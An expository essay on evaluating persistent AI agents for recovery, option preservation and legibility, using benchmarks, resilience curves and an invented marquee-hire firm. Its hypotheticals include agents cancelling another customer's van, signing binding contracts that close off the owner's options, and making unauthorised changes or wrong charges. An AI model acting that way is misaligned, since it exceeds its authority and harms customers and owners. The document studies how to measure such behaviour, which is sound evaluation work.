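# Measuring recovery, option preservation and legibility in persistent AI agents

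## Persistent agents and the three properties

A persistent agent is an AI system whose stored state and effects on its surroundings carry over from one task to the next. An assistant that runs a company's calendar for months is a persistent agent, unlike a chatbot that answers a question and keeps nothing. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, that developers usually build and test language-model agents to start afresh at each task. Once an agent keeps notes, files, passwords and unfinished work, both its errors and its good habits outlast the tasks that produced them. Three properties then matter to the people around it: whether it recovers when conditions change, whether it leaves future choices open, and whether those who work with it can follow what it is doing.

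### Model, harness, episode, stream

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To book a van or file an invoice, it needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model and the harness together form an agent. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) lists the usual parts of a harness. A loop feeds the model the current state, detects tool requests in its output, runs the tools and returns the results, repeating until the task looks complete. Another component selects what enters the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, and a third keeps records between sessions. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds that the harness also determines when to check results, how to handle failures and when to stop. The term is still new, and *Externalization in LLM Agents*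 (2026) presents its account as a synthesis of current practice rather than a closed definition.

An episode is one task attempt that starts from a fixed initial state and ends with a score. Episodes are convenient because the past cannot matter. If the current instructions are clean and the current tool calls are authorised, the agent is behaving well. A stream is an ordered series of tasks through which the agent's state carries over, so a fact it discovers in the third task can save it work or mislead it in the tenth. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built streams of 16, 24 or 32 tasks in simulated applications, several of which involve booking cinema seats, railway tickets or medical appointments.

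### What carries over

In an invented example, a firm hires out marquees, tables and chairs. It has an owner, an office manager who comes in three days a week, and an outside accountant whose own software agent reads the invoices every quarter. For a year the firm's agent answers enquiries, checks the stock calendar, takes deposits, books delivery vans and keeps the customer records. The year of bookings is a stream, and each booking in it could serve as an episode.

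Ding and colleagues call persistent agents "always-on agents" and define them by three conditions. An agent must keep its identity across restarts, own lasting state that it can alter, and use that state in later actions, so a file that nothing ever reads does not count. The agent need not run continuously, and one that starts once each morning and reads yesterday's notes qualifies. An agent that runs day and night is excluded if it wipes its state after every enquiry.

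A persistent agent's state includes much more than memory. Ding and colleagues sort it into three layers. The first holds what the agent carries forward: records of past conversations, facts about customers, routines that worked before, open commitments (such as a price promised to a bride's mother until Friday), and conditions that will trigger a later action. The second holds permissions and bookkeeping, such as the login for the payment account, the limits on its use, and the record of where each fact came from. The third consists of the agent's effects on the outside world, such as emails sent, refunds issued, vans booked, and files deleted. Many of these actions can't be literally undone, so the agent can only compensate for them, for example by sending an apology or claiming a refund.

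Restoring the agent from a backup does not help much here, and can make things worse. Ding and colleagues describe work on agents that word their requests slightly differently after a restore. The outside system treats each retry as a new request, so the van company is paid twice.

*Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a long-horizon task, which has one objective that takes many steps, from a long-lived setting, which spans many objectives and outlasts each of them. A persistent agent works in a long-lived setting, so running for a long time is not enough to make an agent persistent. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described a system of three agents that built complete web applications over several hours, with structured notes to pass the work from one session to the next. That is a long-horizon task, because it ends when the application works.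 The marquee firm's work has no such endpoint, and the year is only the period under observation. A customer's remark in March that his lower field floods still matters the following June, long after the March job is over. Some work is done only for the sake of later work. In an example from Dou and colleagues, a request to prepare a report and to use the same format from then on contains one task that ends with the report and another that applies to every report after it.

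The two accounts set different requirements for calling an agent persistent. Dou and colleagues require the agent to look after the conditions that its tasks share, so long-term memory that only serves the current task is not enough. Ding and colleagues require only that stored state affect later action. The looser test seems better for measurement because it includes agents that never look after their own notes, which are exactly the kind whose recovery needs testing.

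### A fixed model in a changing agent

Most deployed agents run on frozen weights, meaning that the numbers the model learned in training no longer change. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual updates. An agent with frozen weights can still change, so the agent that passed its tests in January may not be the same agent in December. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, gives the clearest account of why, separating three places where a system can adapt after release.

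In-context adaptation lasts for a single session. If the office manager mentions at nine o'clock that the blue marquee is torn, the agent stops offering it for the rest of that conversation, but the next session starts without that fact. In storage-based adaptation, the agent records the tear in an external store, such as the stock notes, and reads them in Tuesday's session. In parameter-based adaptation, the weights change in response to experience, for instance through continual training on the firm's past bookings. A system with none of these mechanisms is frozen in the strict sense. Pacchiardi and colleagues write the system's output as a draw from p(· | z, x), where x is the query and z the internal state, so the same question can get a different answer whenever z has changed, even if the weights have not. They leave the environment's own dynamics largely out of the model, which is a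 real omission for the marquee firm because a van booked for Saturday constrains the agent even if every note about it disappears.

Stored state can have a large effect on an agent's performance. Huang and colleagues ran each of 20 models through the same tasks twice, with identical tools and budgets, once keeping what the model had saved and once clearing it between tasks. Every model scored higher with its saved experience, and GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 25.86 to 77.50 out of 100. Part of the gap comes from the study's design, because the budgets were deliberately set to make it hard to rediscover everything in each task. However, firms that pay for their agents' computing time also have limited budgets.

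Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested frozen models on 97 simulated bank-service tasks, with four attempts at each. After a failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and could write one rule into an external memory. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate on a single attempt rose from 0.248 without the memory to 0.397 with it. All three authors work for the company that makes the memory system. The agent also repeated the same tasks after being given the correct actions, so the result is better evidence that stored text changes behaviour than that the agent learned banking.

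Stored state can also do harm by itself. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents with no memories, neutral memories and biased memories. The biased memories degraded tool use in every model tested, while the neutral ones did little damage.

The damage can occur even without a bad entry at the start. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising makes a record less accurate. In the firm's files, "would like white linen if you have it" might become "white linen only" after several summaries, and the agent would then turn down a booking that the customer would happily have made.

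Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases by the provider from the three kinds of adaptation, but an agent that works for a year may well undergo a change of model. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) separates three claims that an operator could make: that the model performs well, that the stored state improves performance, and that the agent's behaviour survives the replacement of the model. Evidence for the first two does not establish the third. Stored notes seem to transfer between models to some extent. When Tablan and colleagues let each of two models read the other's memory, Mistral Large gained 0.224 in single-attempt success over its own no-memory score and Claude Sonnet 5 gained 0.066. The harness may transfer less well. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that engineers added resets to the harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended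 to finish early as it neared the limit of its context window. It warns that such assumptions about a model can become outdated as models improve.

### Recovery

A distribution shift is a change in the tasks, tools, rules or data an agent meets that makes some of what it learned wrong. Huang and colleagues sort the shifts in their streams by what changes: rules, the location or structure of resources, permissions, the availability of items or time slots, the tools that can complete an operation, or several of these at once. They don't tell the agent about any of the shifts, so it has to discover them from their effects.

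Recovery is the return of performance, or of correct stored knowledge, to a stated reference level after a shift. Suppose the marquee firm's delivery contractor accepts 96 of every 100 requests until April, when it starts requiring 72 hours' notice instead of 48 without announcing the change. In the good case, acceptances drop for a week, the agent traces the refusals to the notice period and corrects its note, and acceptances rise back to 95 of every 100. In the bad case, the agent pays a rush fee whenever the contractor refuses. Each job looks fine because the marquees arrive, but the agent's note still lists 48 hours and the fees continue all summer.

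The agent can also lose valid information when it corrects the note. For example, it might fix the stale fact by rewriting the whole entry on the contractor, and in doing so drop the depot's gate code, which is still valid. Keeping stored knowledge that is still valid after a shift is called retention, and it needs to be checked separately from recovery.

Whether an agent has recovered depends on the reference level. One choice is the April figure of 96, but if many customers book less than three days ahead, no agent using that contractor can reach it again. A fresh agent that starts work under the 72-hour rule would then be a fairer comparison. Either choice is acceptable, but the same agent can count as recovered under one and not under the other.

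### Option preservation

An option is an outcome that a named party can still bring about within a stated time and cost. Option preservation is the degree to which an agent's actions keep options available, with losses measured against a stated baseline.

Say the owner is thinking of giving up Sunday work and has promised herself a decision by the end of May. An agent that takes June Sundays as provisional bookings, with refundable deposits, fills the calendar and leaves her free to decide. A failure to preserve options could look like good management. Asked to cut storage costs, the agent finds a ten per cent discount and signs a twelve-month contract with no exit clause. It has followed its instructions, but the owner had been looking at a cheaper yard across the river and can no longer move there without paying for both.

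An option-preservation score depends on whose options it counts. A strict no-refund policy protects the firm's freedom to spend its deposits but takes away the customer's freedom to cancel, so a score that covers only the owner would improve while customers lost options. The score also depends on the baseline. If an early-payment discount lapses on 1 May, the loss counts against the agent if it sat on the invoice, but not if nobody could have used the discount anyway. Some options are worth closing, because a firm can't hire out marquees without committing to dates. The score measures only which options remain available, so whether closing one was worthwhile has to be judged separately.

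### Legibility

Legibility is how accurately and easily a collaborator can infer what an agent did, why, and what it will do next. A collaborator is a person or another agent who must understand, direct, check or continue the agent's work.

The office manager returns from two weeks' leave to nine open enquiries. If the agent is legible, she needs ten minutes to read a page of notes, correctly identify the two customers who have been promised a price, and see that the agent will release the unpaid bookings on Monday. If it is illegible, she has to read a four-hundred-line log of every calendar check and message sent. The log is complete, but she misses the discount promised in line 212 and quotes the customer the full price. A short, fluent summary that omitted the discount would mislead her just as badly, and probably with less warning. Legibility is therefore defined by what the reader can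 correctly infer and how much time and effort that takes, because her feeling of having understood is weaker evidence.

Legibility depends on who is reading and what they need to do. The accountant's agent may easily process invoice codes that mean nothing to the owner, while a friendly paragraph that suits the owner may leave the accountant's agent unable to tell a refundable deposit from income. Checking last month's deposits also requires different information from taking over the bookings on a Saturday morning.

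### How existing benchmarks divide the problem

Separate benchmarks already contain much of what a test of the marquee agent would need. Ding and colleagues compare families of benchmarks against six demands of persistent operation: memory across several users, handling of stale information, social relations and changing beliefs, real actions with side effects, limits of privacy or consent, and recovery after a bad memory. One family consists of questions about long conversation histories. Another tests whether earlier experience improves later actions, and a third tests whether the agent notices that a stored fact has expired. Each family's format limits what it can measure. A question with a right answer can't account for a customer's request for deletion, and many realistic computer tasks reset the environment after each attempt, which removes the persistence being tested.

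None of the widely adopted benchmarks in the survey meets more than five of the six demands, and none combines real action, recovery and a privacy or consent boundary. Recovery has the least coverage, with only 27 of the 435 works offering any mechanism for rolling back decisions based on bad state. Ding and colleagues present their collection as a scoped map of the field, not a census. But they deliberately searched for work on rollback and permissions, so the gap should look smaller in their collection than it would in a neutral search.

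In the survey, "recovery" means restoring a good state after a bad memory, which is narrower than returning to a reference level after any shift. Work on the wider meaning has progressed since then. Huang and colleagues built ReScopeBench, which checks both task scores and the correctness of saved knowledge after each silent change. It does not score which options the agent's actions leave open to other people, or whether a colleague could take over the agent's work halfway through. Separate literatures cover those questions, and no known benchmark measures all three properties in one agent.

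Measuring the three properties separately has a drawback, because one action can raise one property and lower another. In response to the 72-hour rule, the marquee agent might sign an exclusive one-year contract with a rival delivery company. Acceptances would return to 96 within a day, and the agent would score well on a recovery test. But the owner would be unable to change carriers until the following spring, and the office manager would have no way to tell why the agent had signed unless it wrote down its reason.

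## What an average over episodes leaves out

Most published scores for agents are averages over episodes. A tester runs one episode for each task in a set, grades its final state, and takes the mean of the grades. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this mean success rate as the dominant way of evaluating agents.

Let s₀ be the starting state, including both the agent's notes and its surroundings, and let f(x, s) be the state that the agent leaves behind after working on task x from state s. The grader g turns a final state into a mark between 0 and 1. Over N tasks, the episode score is

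M = (1/N) Σ g(f(xᵢ, s₀)).

In a stream, the agent would start each task from whatever the previous task left behind, so sᵢ = f(xᵢ, sᵢ₋₁). Computing M therefore discards three things.

Resetting discards the state an agent carries from one task to the next. Every attempt begins from s₀, so if an agent wrote down a 48-hour notice period in March, the evaluation misses how that note affects its work in April. Averaging discards the order of the tasks, because the average is the same in any order. Grading only the endpoint discards every effect that g does not check. If the grader checks only that a van is booked for Saturday, the marquee firm's agent earns full marks even if it got the van by cancelling another customer's delivery.

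### Three agents with the same average

Suppose three agents each run the firm's bookings for ten weeks, and the weekly score is the share of jobs that go right. After week five, the delivery contractor changes its notice period.

| Agent | Weeks 1–5 | Week 6 | Week 7 | Week 8 | Week 9 | Week 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 each | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 1.0 each | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
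| C | 1.0 each | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

All three agents average 0.8. Agent A is steady throughout. B falls furthest but returns to its old level by week ten, while C loses 0.4 and regains none of it. An owner choosing an agent for week eleven would probably want B.

Splitting the scores at the rule change doesn't distinguish B from C, since both average 1.0 before it and 0.6 after. The standard deviation is 0 for A, 0.20 for C and 0.28 for B, which makes the agent that recovered look the least dependable. Reversing the order of B's last five weekly scores would show declining performance instead of recovery, but the mean and standard deviation would stay the same. Only measures that use the scores in sequence, such as the time taken to return to a reference level, can show that B recovered and C did not.

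A tester who reset the agents before every job might never see these curves. If B's trouble in week six came from a note it wrote in week two, a reset would have erased the note and prevented the trouble.

### The same memory at session 8 and session 50

An agent's performance can decline because its memory fills up, even if the rules stay the same. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) measured this with AgingBench, a benchmark that repeats the same questions to an agent as its history grows.

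A program generates the history. Each session is an everyday conversation on one of six themes, such as household budgets, research papers or a software project, with planted facts in between. In one history, the user mentions a library membership number, 46912, in session 1, and an uncle's and a cousin's numbers come up later. At fixed checkpoints, the testers freeze the memory, ask for the user's number and score the answer against a key by rule, without using a language model. The main runs last 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), with ten checkpoints from session 8 onwards. Other runs last 200 sessions and vary one source of difficulty at a time. The study covers ten memory systems and six models.

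Zhu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of degradation, which they call aging, and calculate a separate loss for each.

| Kind of aging | What happens | How to calculate the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Summarising and rewriting drop details | Share of planted facts missing from memory at the last checkpoint |
| Interference | Similar entries crowd out a fact that is still in memory | Fall in accuracy from the first checkpoint to the last, on facts still in memory |
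| Revision | A value changes and the agent answers with an old one | Share of changed values for which the agent gives another version at the last checkpoint |
| Maintenance | An operation on the agent, such as a change of model, removes knowledge | Share of early facts kept without the operation, minus the share kept with it |

Measuring the maintenance loss requires a paired control, because a memory loses some facts even when the model stays the same. At session 30, the testers replace the model that writes the memory, keep the model that reads it, and continue the run to session 50. A second run goes through the same history without the replacement. If the memory still holds 70 of 100 early facts at the end of the run without the replacement, but only 50 at the end of the run with it, the change of model accounts for a loss of 0.20.

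The table below gives the losses for six of the ten systems when GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, both maintains and reads the memory.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (keeps the raw history and searches it) | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| MemoryOS (pages, topic summaries and a user profile) | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Summarize (rewrites one summary after every session) | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
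| Consolidating (latest session in full, a summary of the rest) | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Self-managed (a notebook that the model edits) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| SimpleMem (extracts short memory units) | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Systems that keep everything lose no facts, but they often answer with an outdated value. Consolidating nearly always gives the current value but loses almost every fact that never changed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that no system is best on all four losses. This is true, but only by a small margin, since no loss exceeds 0.11 for SimpleMem here, or 0.04 for the self-managed notebook with Claude Haiku 5.5. Small differences in the table also mean little. For example, the maintenance loss of 0.24 for Summarize has a standard deviation of 0.50 across 18 histories.

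The change between checkpoints is the clearest evidence against testing only a fresh agent. With the whole history in view, GPT-4o mini answered 93 per cent of the fact questions correctly at session 8 and 8 per cent at session 50, while GPT-6 Luna fell only from 100 to 94 per cent. But when both models had to search a raw history, they ended close together, at 58 and 62 per cent, because a better model can't use a passage that the search doesn't return. Even with the full history, GPT-6 Luna got much worse at counting how many times a value had changed, answering correctly 92 per cent of the time after six versions and 6 per cent after thirty.

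Upgrading a model can also do damage. When the newer Haiku 5.5 took over the upkeep of a Consolidating memory built by Claude Haiku 4.5, the maintenance loss was 0.64. Testing either model from a clean start would not have revealed this loss.

Some losses are abrupt. In one history, the user mentions a favourite cosmetics brand once, in session 4. The Summarize system recorded the brand, but the line moved towards the end of the summary as the text grew. Between sessions 30 and 35, the system cut the overlong summary from the bottom, which removed the brand. A notebook run by GPT-4o mini deleted 86 notes in a single update after session 24, leaving five. It then named brands that other people liked instead of the user's favourite.

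### Locating the fault

The same wrong answer can come from three stages: the agent never stored the fact properly, the search failed to find it, or the model had it in view and misused it. Zhu and colleagues separate these stages by replacing parts of the agent with an oracle, a substitute that always supplies the right material. In condition P1 the agent works normally. In P2 the oracle retrieves the relevant items from the agent's own store. In P3 it supplies the original passages of conversation, bypassing both storage and search. Both oracles return the competing values too, so the model still has to tell them apart. The three errors are

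retrieval = Acc(P2) − Acc(P1)

writing = Acc(P3) − Acc(P2)

use = 1 − Acc(P3).

If accuracy were 0.50, 0.70 and 0.95 under the three conditions, retrieval would account for 0.20 of the 0.50 shortfall in accuracy, writing for 0.25 and use for 0.05. When memories go into the prompt whole, there is no search to replace, so the testers check whether the right value appears in the text.

An episode score can give the same zero to failures that need different repairs. In one example, a user's budget app works with ZephyrBank, and another person's app works with StarlingBank. Asked at session 50 which bank the user's app works with, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank, so each would score zero. Naive RAG, LightMem and MemoryOS answered correctly once the oracle did their searching. Mem0, Summarize and Consolidating needed the original conversation, so improving their search would not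 have helped. Zhu and colleagues use these profiles to suggest which stage to repair, not as an exact account of causes, which seems right because the stages interact.

AgingBench accounts for the state an agent carries between sessions and the order of those sessions, but under artificial conditions. The 50-session histories contain as much competing material as the 200-session ones, so the losses can't be read as monthly rates for a working assistant. Most questions are also direct requests for a name or a number. When the testers instead set a task that depended on such a fact, such as writing an email to the user's nutritionist, accuracy fell, and only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing detail. The benchmark also grades only replies, so it doesn't measure what an agent does to calendars, accounts or other people.

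### Repeated runs and longer tasks

Running the same task several times from the same start reveals how far an agent's success depends on luck. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task from two benchmarks. GAIA contributed 165 tasks that need web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and τ-bench, a customer-service simulation, contributed 26 tasks that remained after the removal of faulty ones. If p̂ₜ is the share of successful runs on task t, and T is the number of tasks, outcome consistency is

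C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

Two agents could each succeed 80 per cent of the time on the same five tasks. One always completes the same four tasks and always fails the fifth, so C is 1. The other succeeds in four of five runs on every task, so C is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The owner of the marquee firm could use the first agent and give the fifth kind of job to a person, but she would have to check all of the second agent's work.

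An agent that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent, so C is only useful alongside the success rate. C can also be misleading when there are few runs. Over five runs, an agent that succeeds or fails at random with equal probability would still score 0.2 on average, because small samples are often uneven by chance.

Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability by giving equal weight to consistency, robustness (whether performance survives faults, altered formats and rephrased instructions) and predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results). Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. The evidence is limited to two benchmarks with one harness each, and other weightings are possible. Still, the result shows that one can't infer reliability from a rising success rate.

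Average scores also mix short tasks with long ones. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, sorted 396 tasks into four groups by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. They ran ten open-weight models three times on each task in each of two harnesses. In the standard harness, the mean success rate on a single attempt fell from 76.3 per cent on the shortest tasks to 52.1 per cent on the longest. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on short tasks, at 75.8 and 74.7 per cent, but 34.3 and 54.5 per cent on the longest. Length mattered far more in some kinds of work than in others. When partly finished tasks received credit, the software engineering score fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while the document processing score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

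Khanal and colleagues also report that the variance of results more than doubles on longer tasks for the four strongest models, which they interpret as a sign of capability. But most of the increase follows from the change in success rates. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, so a model's results become more variable when its success rate drops from 93.9 to 83.2 per cent. That drop would raise the variance by a factor of 2.4, and the reported factor is 2.6.

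Repetition and sorting by length do not restore what the reset removed. The second harness in the study gave each model a scratchpad for notes. On the longer tasks, the scratchpad did not improve any model's partial-credit score and lowered it for six of the ten. Huang and colleagues found that every model they tested did better when it kept its saved experience across a stream of tasks. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the reset probably explains part of the difference in results. Maintaining a scratchpad takes steps, and when it is emptied before each task, its notes are not available in later tasks where they might have helped.

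### The timing of the first failure

Survival analysis records when a failure occurs as well as whether it does. Its basic quantity is the hazard h(t), the probability of failing at step t for a run that has got that far. The share of runs still going after step t is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Runs that end without a failure stay in the calculation as censored cases, meaning the analyst knows only that no failure had happened by the end of the run.

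*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied the method to a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the run, or wait for a larger one at the end. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, agents took the small reward in 17.6 per cent of runs, including 6.2 per cent at the first step. The hazard therefore falls from 6.2 per cent at the first step to an average of about 0.7 per cent at each later step, a drop that the final failure rate of 17.6 per cent does not show.

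The timing of failures differed between models. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low risk throughout, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B had both an early and a late peak. A supervisor would therefore want to check Gemini's early steps and both the early and late steps of Llama. Bogdanov and colleagues also used the hazard to compare conditions. Giving an agent the persona of a child multiplied its odds of failing at any given step by 8.65, relative to an adult persona. The task is very artificial, though, and choosing between its two permitted actions is very different from running a business.

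Survival analysis has a more basic limit for persistent agents, because it usually stops at the first failure. If a score below 0.7 counts as a failure, agent A survives all ten weeks, while B and C both fail in week six. The analysis therefore separates A from the other two but leaves out B's later return to 1.0.

### Effects outside the final check

Finding what endpoint grading misses requires examining the whole run. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check the full record of each interaction for breaches of four rules: no unauthorised changes, correct amounts of money, proper identity checks, and no bending of company policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones.

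Rabanser and colleagues score safety as 1 minus the probability of a breach times its average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. An agent that commits a high-severity breach in two of every 100 tasks would still score 0.98. They recognise this problem, and they leave safety out of their overall average and treat any deterioration in it as violating a hard constraint.

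Reading the full record helps only with harms that someone has thought to list. For example, the twelve-month storage contract that tied the marquee firm's owner to one yard would break none of the four rules. The language model that reads the record can also make mistakes.

### What episodes do well, and what they can be made to do

Episode scores are popular for good reasons: they are cheap, repeatable and comparable. Khanal and colleagues put the cost of an episode at about half a US cent, and the whole study of 23,392 episodes at 80 to 120 dollars. Episodes are repeatable because each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the files. In a stream, by contrast, an agent that double-books a marquee in week two gives itself a harder week three, so two agents soon face different problems and it becomes difficult to say which is better.

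Independent attempts also make the statistics easier. With 99 tasks and a success rate of 0.8, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 99), or about 0.04. A 50-session history gives only one example of a decline, however many questions it contains. This seems a bigger obstacle than money, since running one AgingBench memory system with one model over 18 histories cost about $1 to $18 in model fees.

Testers can also put the missing history into an episode's starting state. At an AgingBench checkpoint, for example, they freeze a memory that is 50 sessions old, question the agent, and let nothing from the questions back into the memory. This restores the carried state, at least the kind that the testers load. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that stored memories, resumable task records, learned skills and lasting authority are not interchangeable.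 Testers who load a year of old notes therefore learn little about how the agent would handle permissions accumulated over a year.

A longer episode also captures some of the carried state that would otherwise be lost, but only what is carried within that episode. Some researchers summarise performance on long tasks as a time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that an agent completes with 50% success. Zhu and Cai caution that human time is a proxy for task difficulty and does not indicate how long an agent can safely work unattended.

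Neither change alone restores order in time, because averaging ten stateful episodes still discards it. The tester also has to report the scores by the age of the state, as Zhu and colleagues do with their curves. Neither change reveals unchecked effects either, since detecting those takes a grader that looks at more of the run and its surroundings. Even with such a grader, the final reset interferes with measuring recovery. In their review, Zhu and Cai found that tests of verification and recovery were often incomplete or confined to settings that the tester could reset. If the agent cancels the wrong van during such a test, the reset puts the van back, and nobody learns whether the agent could have done so itself.

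## Measuring recovery from a performance curve

A performance curve plots an agent's score against time. Engineers who study power grids and railways often call it a resilience curve, but *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends "performance curve" because the vertical axis usually shows performance, not resilience. After a distribution shift, a tester can use the curve to measure four things: how far the score fell, how long it took to return, how large the total loss was, and how far the score was still below its earlier level at the end.

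### Four numbers from one curve

Let P(t) be the score in week t and R the reference level. Let s be the first week under the new conditions and e the last week the tester observes, so the window is W = e − s + 1 weeks. The table shows the four measures for agents B and C from the marquee firm, both of which averaged 0.8 over ten weeks. R is their old level of 1.0, the window covers weeks six to ten, and the tolerance ε for counting a return is 0.05.

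| Measure | Formula, for t from s to e | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the drop | D = R − min P(t) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Time to return | T = smallest k with P(s + k − 1) ≥ R − ε | 5 weeks | No return in 5 weeks |
| Area lost | L = Σ (R − P(t)) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Remaining loss | U = R − P(e) | 0 | 0.4 |

B loses 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0, returning in its fifth affected week, while C loses 0.4 five times. The equal areas are no coincidence. If an agent has a mean of M over N weeks, its scores add up to N × M, and subtracting the scores from before the shift leaves the total after it. The area lost is therefore

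L = W × R − (N × M − total before the shift).

The lost area for both B and C is 5 × 1.0 − (10 × 0.8 − 5.0) = 2.0. Any two agents with the same mean, the same start and the same reference level lose the same area, whatever the order of their later scores. The area distinguishes B from C only if the tester keeps measuring after week ten. If both stay at their week-ten level until week 15, B's area remains 2.0 and C's grows to 4.0.

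Agent A scored 0.8 throughout, so it shows no loss on any of the four measures when the reference is its own earlier level. Reports of recovery measures should therefore state the reference level, because otherwise a mediocre agent that never changes will look ideal.

Depth and time to return aren't enough without the area. An agent that scored 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0 would match B on both but lose an area of only 1.5, because it repaired most of the damage in its second week. *Resilience-based performance modeling and decision optimization for transportation network* (2018) describes a similar problem in planning road repairs after a disaster, where two plans can reach a prescribed level of service at about the same time even though one restores much more of the network early.

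The tester should fix the tolerance before the test, because this choice can determine the result. With ε = 0.2, B returns in the fourth week instead of the fifth, and with ε = 0.4, C returns immediately.

When each score is based on only a few jobs, an agent can also appear to recover by chance. Suppose the firm does ten jobs a week, C has a 0.6 chance of getting each one right, and ε is 0.1, so that nine good jobs count as a return. C would get at least nine right by luck in about 5 per cent of weeks, and the probability of this happening at least once in five weeks is 0.21. Requiring two good weeks in a row cuts that probability to under 0.01, but it delays confirmation of every real recovery by a week. Averaging neighbouring weeks also reduces noise, but it hides part of the drop. A three-week moving average raises B's lowest score from 0.2 to 0.4.

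Infrequent testing can miss the drop altogether. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, studied neural networks that learn one task after another. Even with several leading methods for preventing forgetting, the networks lost much of what they had learned when a new task began, and then regained it. De Lange and colleagues call this temporary loss the stability gap. A tester who checked the marquee agents only in weeks five and ten would record 1.0 for B both times and conclude that its performance had not dropped.

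### Engineering and ecology

The area measure comes from earthquake engineering. In 2003, Michel Bruneau and colleagues described the quality of a community's infrastructure as a percentage, Q(t), and defined the loss of resilience as

∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt,

taken from the earthquake to full recovery. If quality falls suddenly and then rises in a straight line, the loss forms a triangle. A 60-point drop that takes ten days to repair gives an area of ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 point-days. B's weekly losses form a stepped version of this triangle. C's form a rectangle with no right-hand edge, so Bruneau's integral has no end point and the tester has to impose one.

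Later engineers also measured the triangle's sides. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) cites work that defines robustness as the lowest level of performance and rapidity as the average slope of the recovery. B has a robustness of 0.2 and a rapidity of 0.2 a week, since it gains 0.8 over four weeks. C has a robustness of 0.6 and a rapidity of zero. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of disruptions to metro services, groups the usual measures into four families: magnitude, duration, integral and rate. The table above covers the first three, and rapidity is a rate.

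One curve records the outcome of one event. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) notes that some researchers therefore use sets of curves, for instance to compare how a system responds to different types of disruption. An agent that copes with a new notice period may still fail when the contractor replaces its booking website. *Network resilience* (2020), a review, describes a way to combine many events into one figure. The analyst sets a maximum acceptable loss and a maximum acceptable recovery time, then estimates the probability that a disruption's effects will stay within both limits. An owner who could accept a drop of 0.5 and a return within four weeks would reject B because it drops too far and C because it doesn't return.

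Ecologists use "resilience" in two senses. C. S. Holling used it in 1973 for the amount of disturbance an ecosystem can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system. Stuart Pimm used it in 1984 for the speed at which a system returns to equilibrium. T measures resilience in Pimm's sense. To measure it in Holling's sense, a tester would have to repeat the test with increasingly large shifts, such as notice periods of 60, 72, 96 and 120 hours, and find the largest from which the agent still recovers. An agent could recover within a week from a 72-hour rule and never recover from a 96-hour one, so a good result in one sense doesn't guarantee a good result in the other.

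### Dynamic regret

Regret is the gap between what an agent scored and what it could have scored with a better policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Static regret compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole stream. Dynamic regret compares it with the best policy for each period:

dynamic regret = Σ (V*(t) − P(t)),

where V*(t) is the best score that any policy could achieve in week t.

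Suppose the marquee firm has only two policies. Ordering vans 48 hours ahead scores 1.0 per week before the contractor's rule change and 0.2 per week after it. Ordering 72 hours ahead scores 0.8 per week before the change, because the firm turns down some late customers, and 1.0 after. Over ten weeks, five before the change and five after, the 48-hour policy totals 6.0 and the 72-hour policy totals 9.0, while switching at the right moment would total 10.0. Agents A, B and C each total 8.0, so all three have a static regret of 1.0 and a dynamic regret of 2.0.

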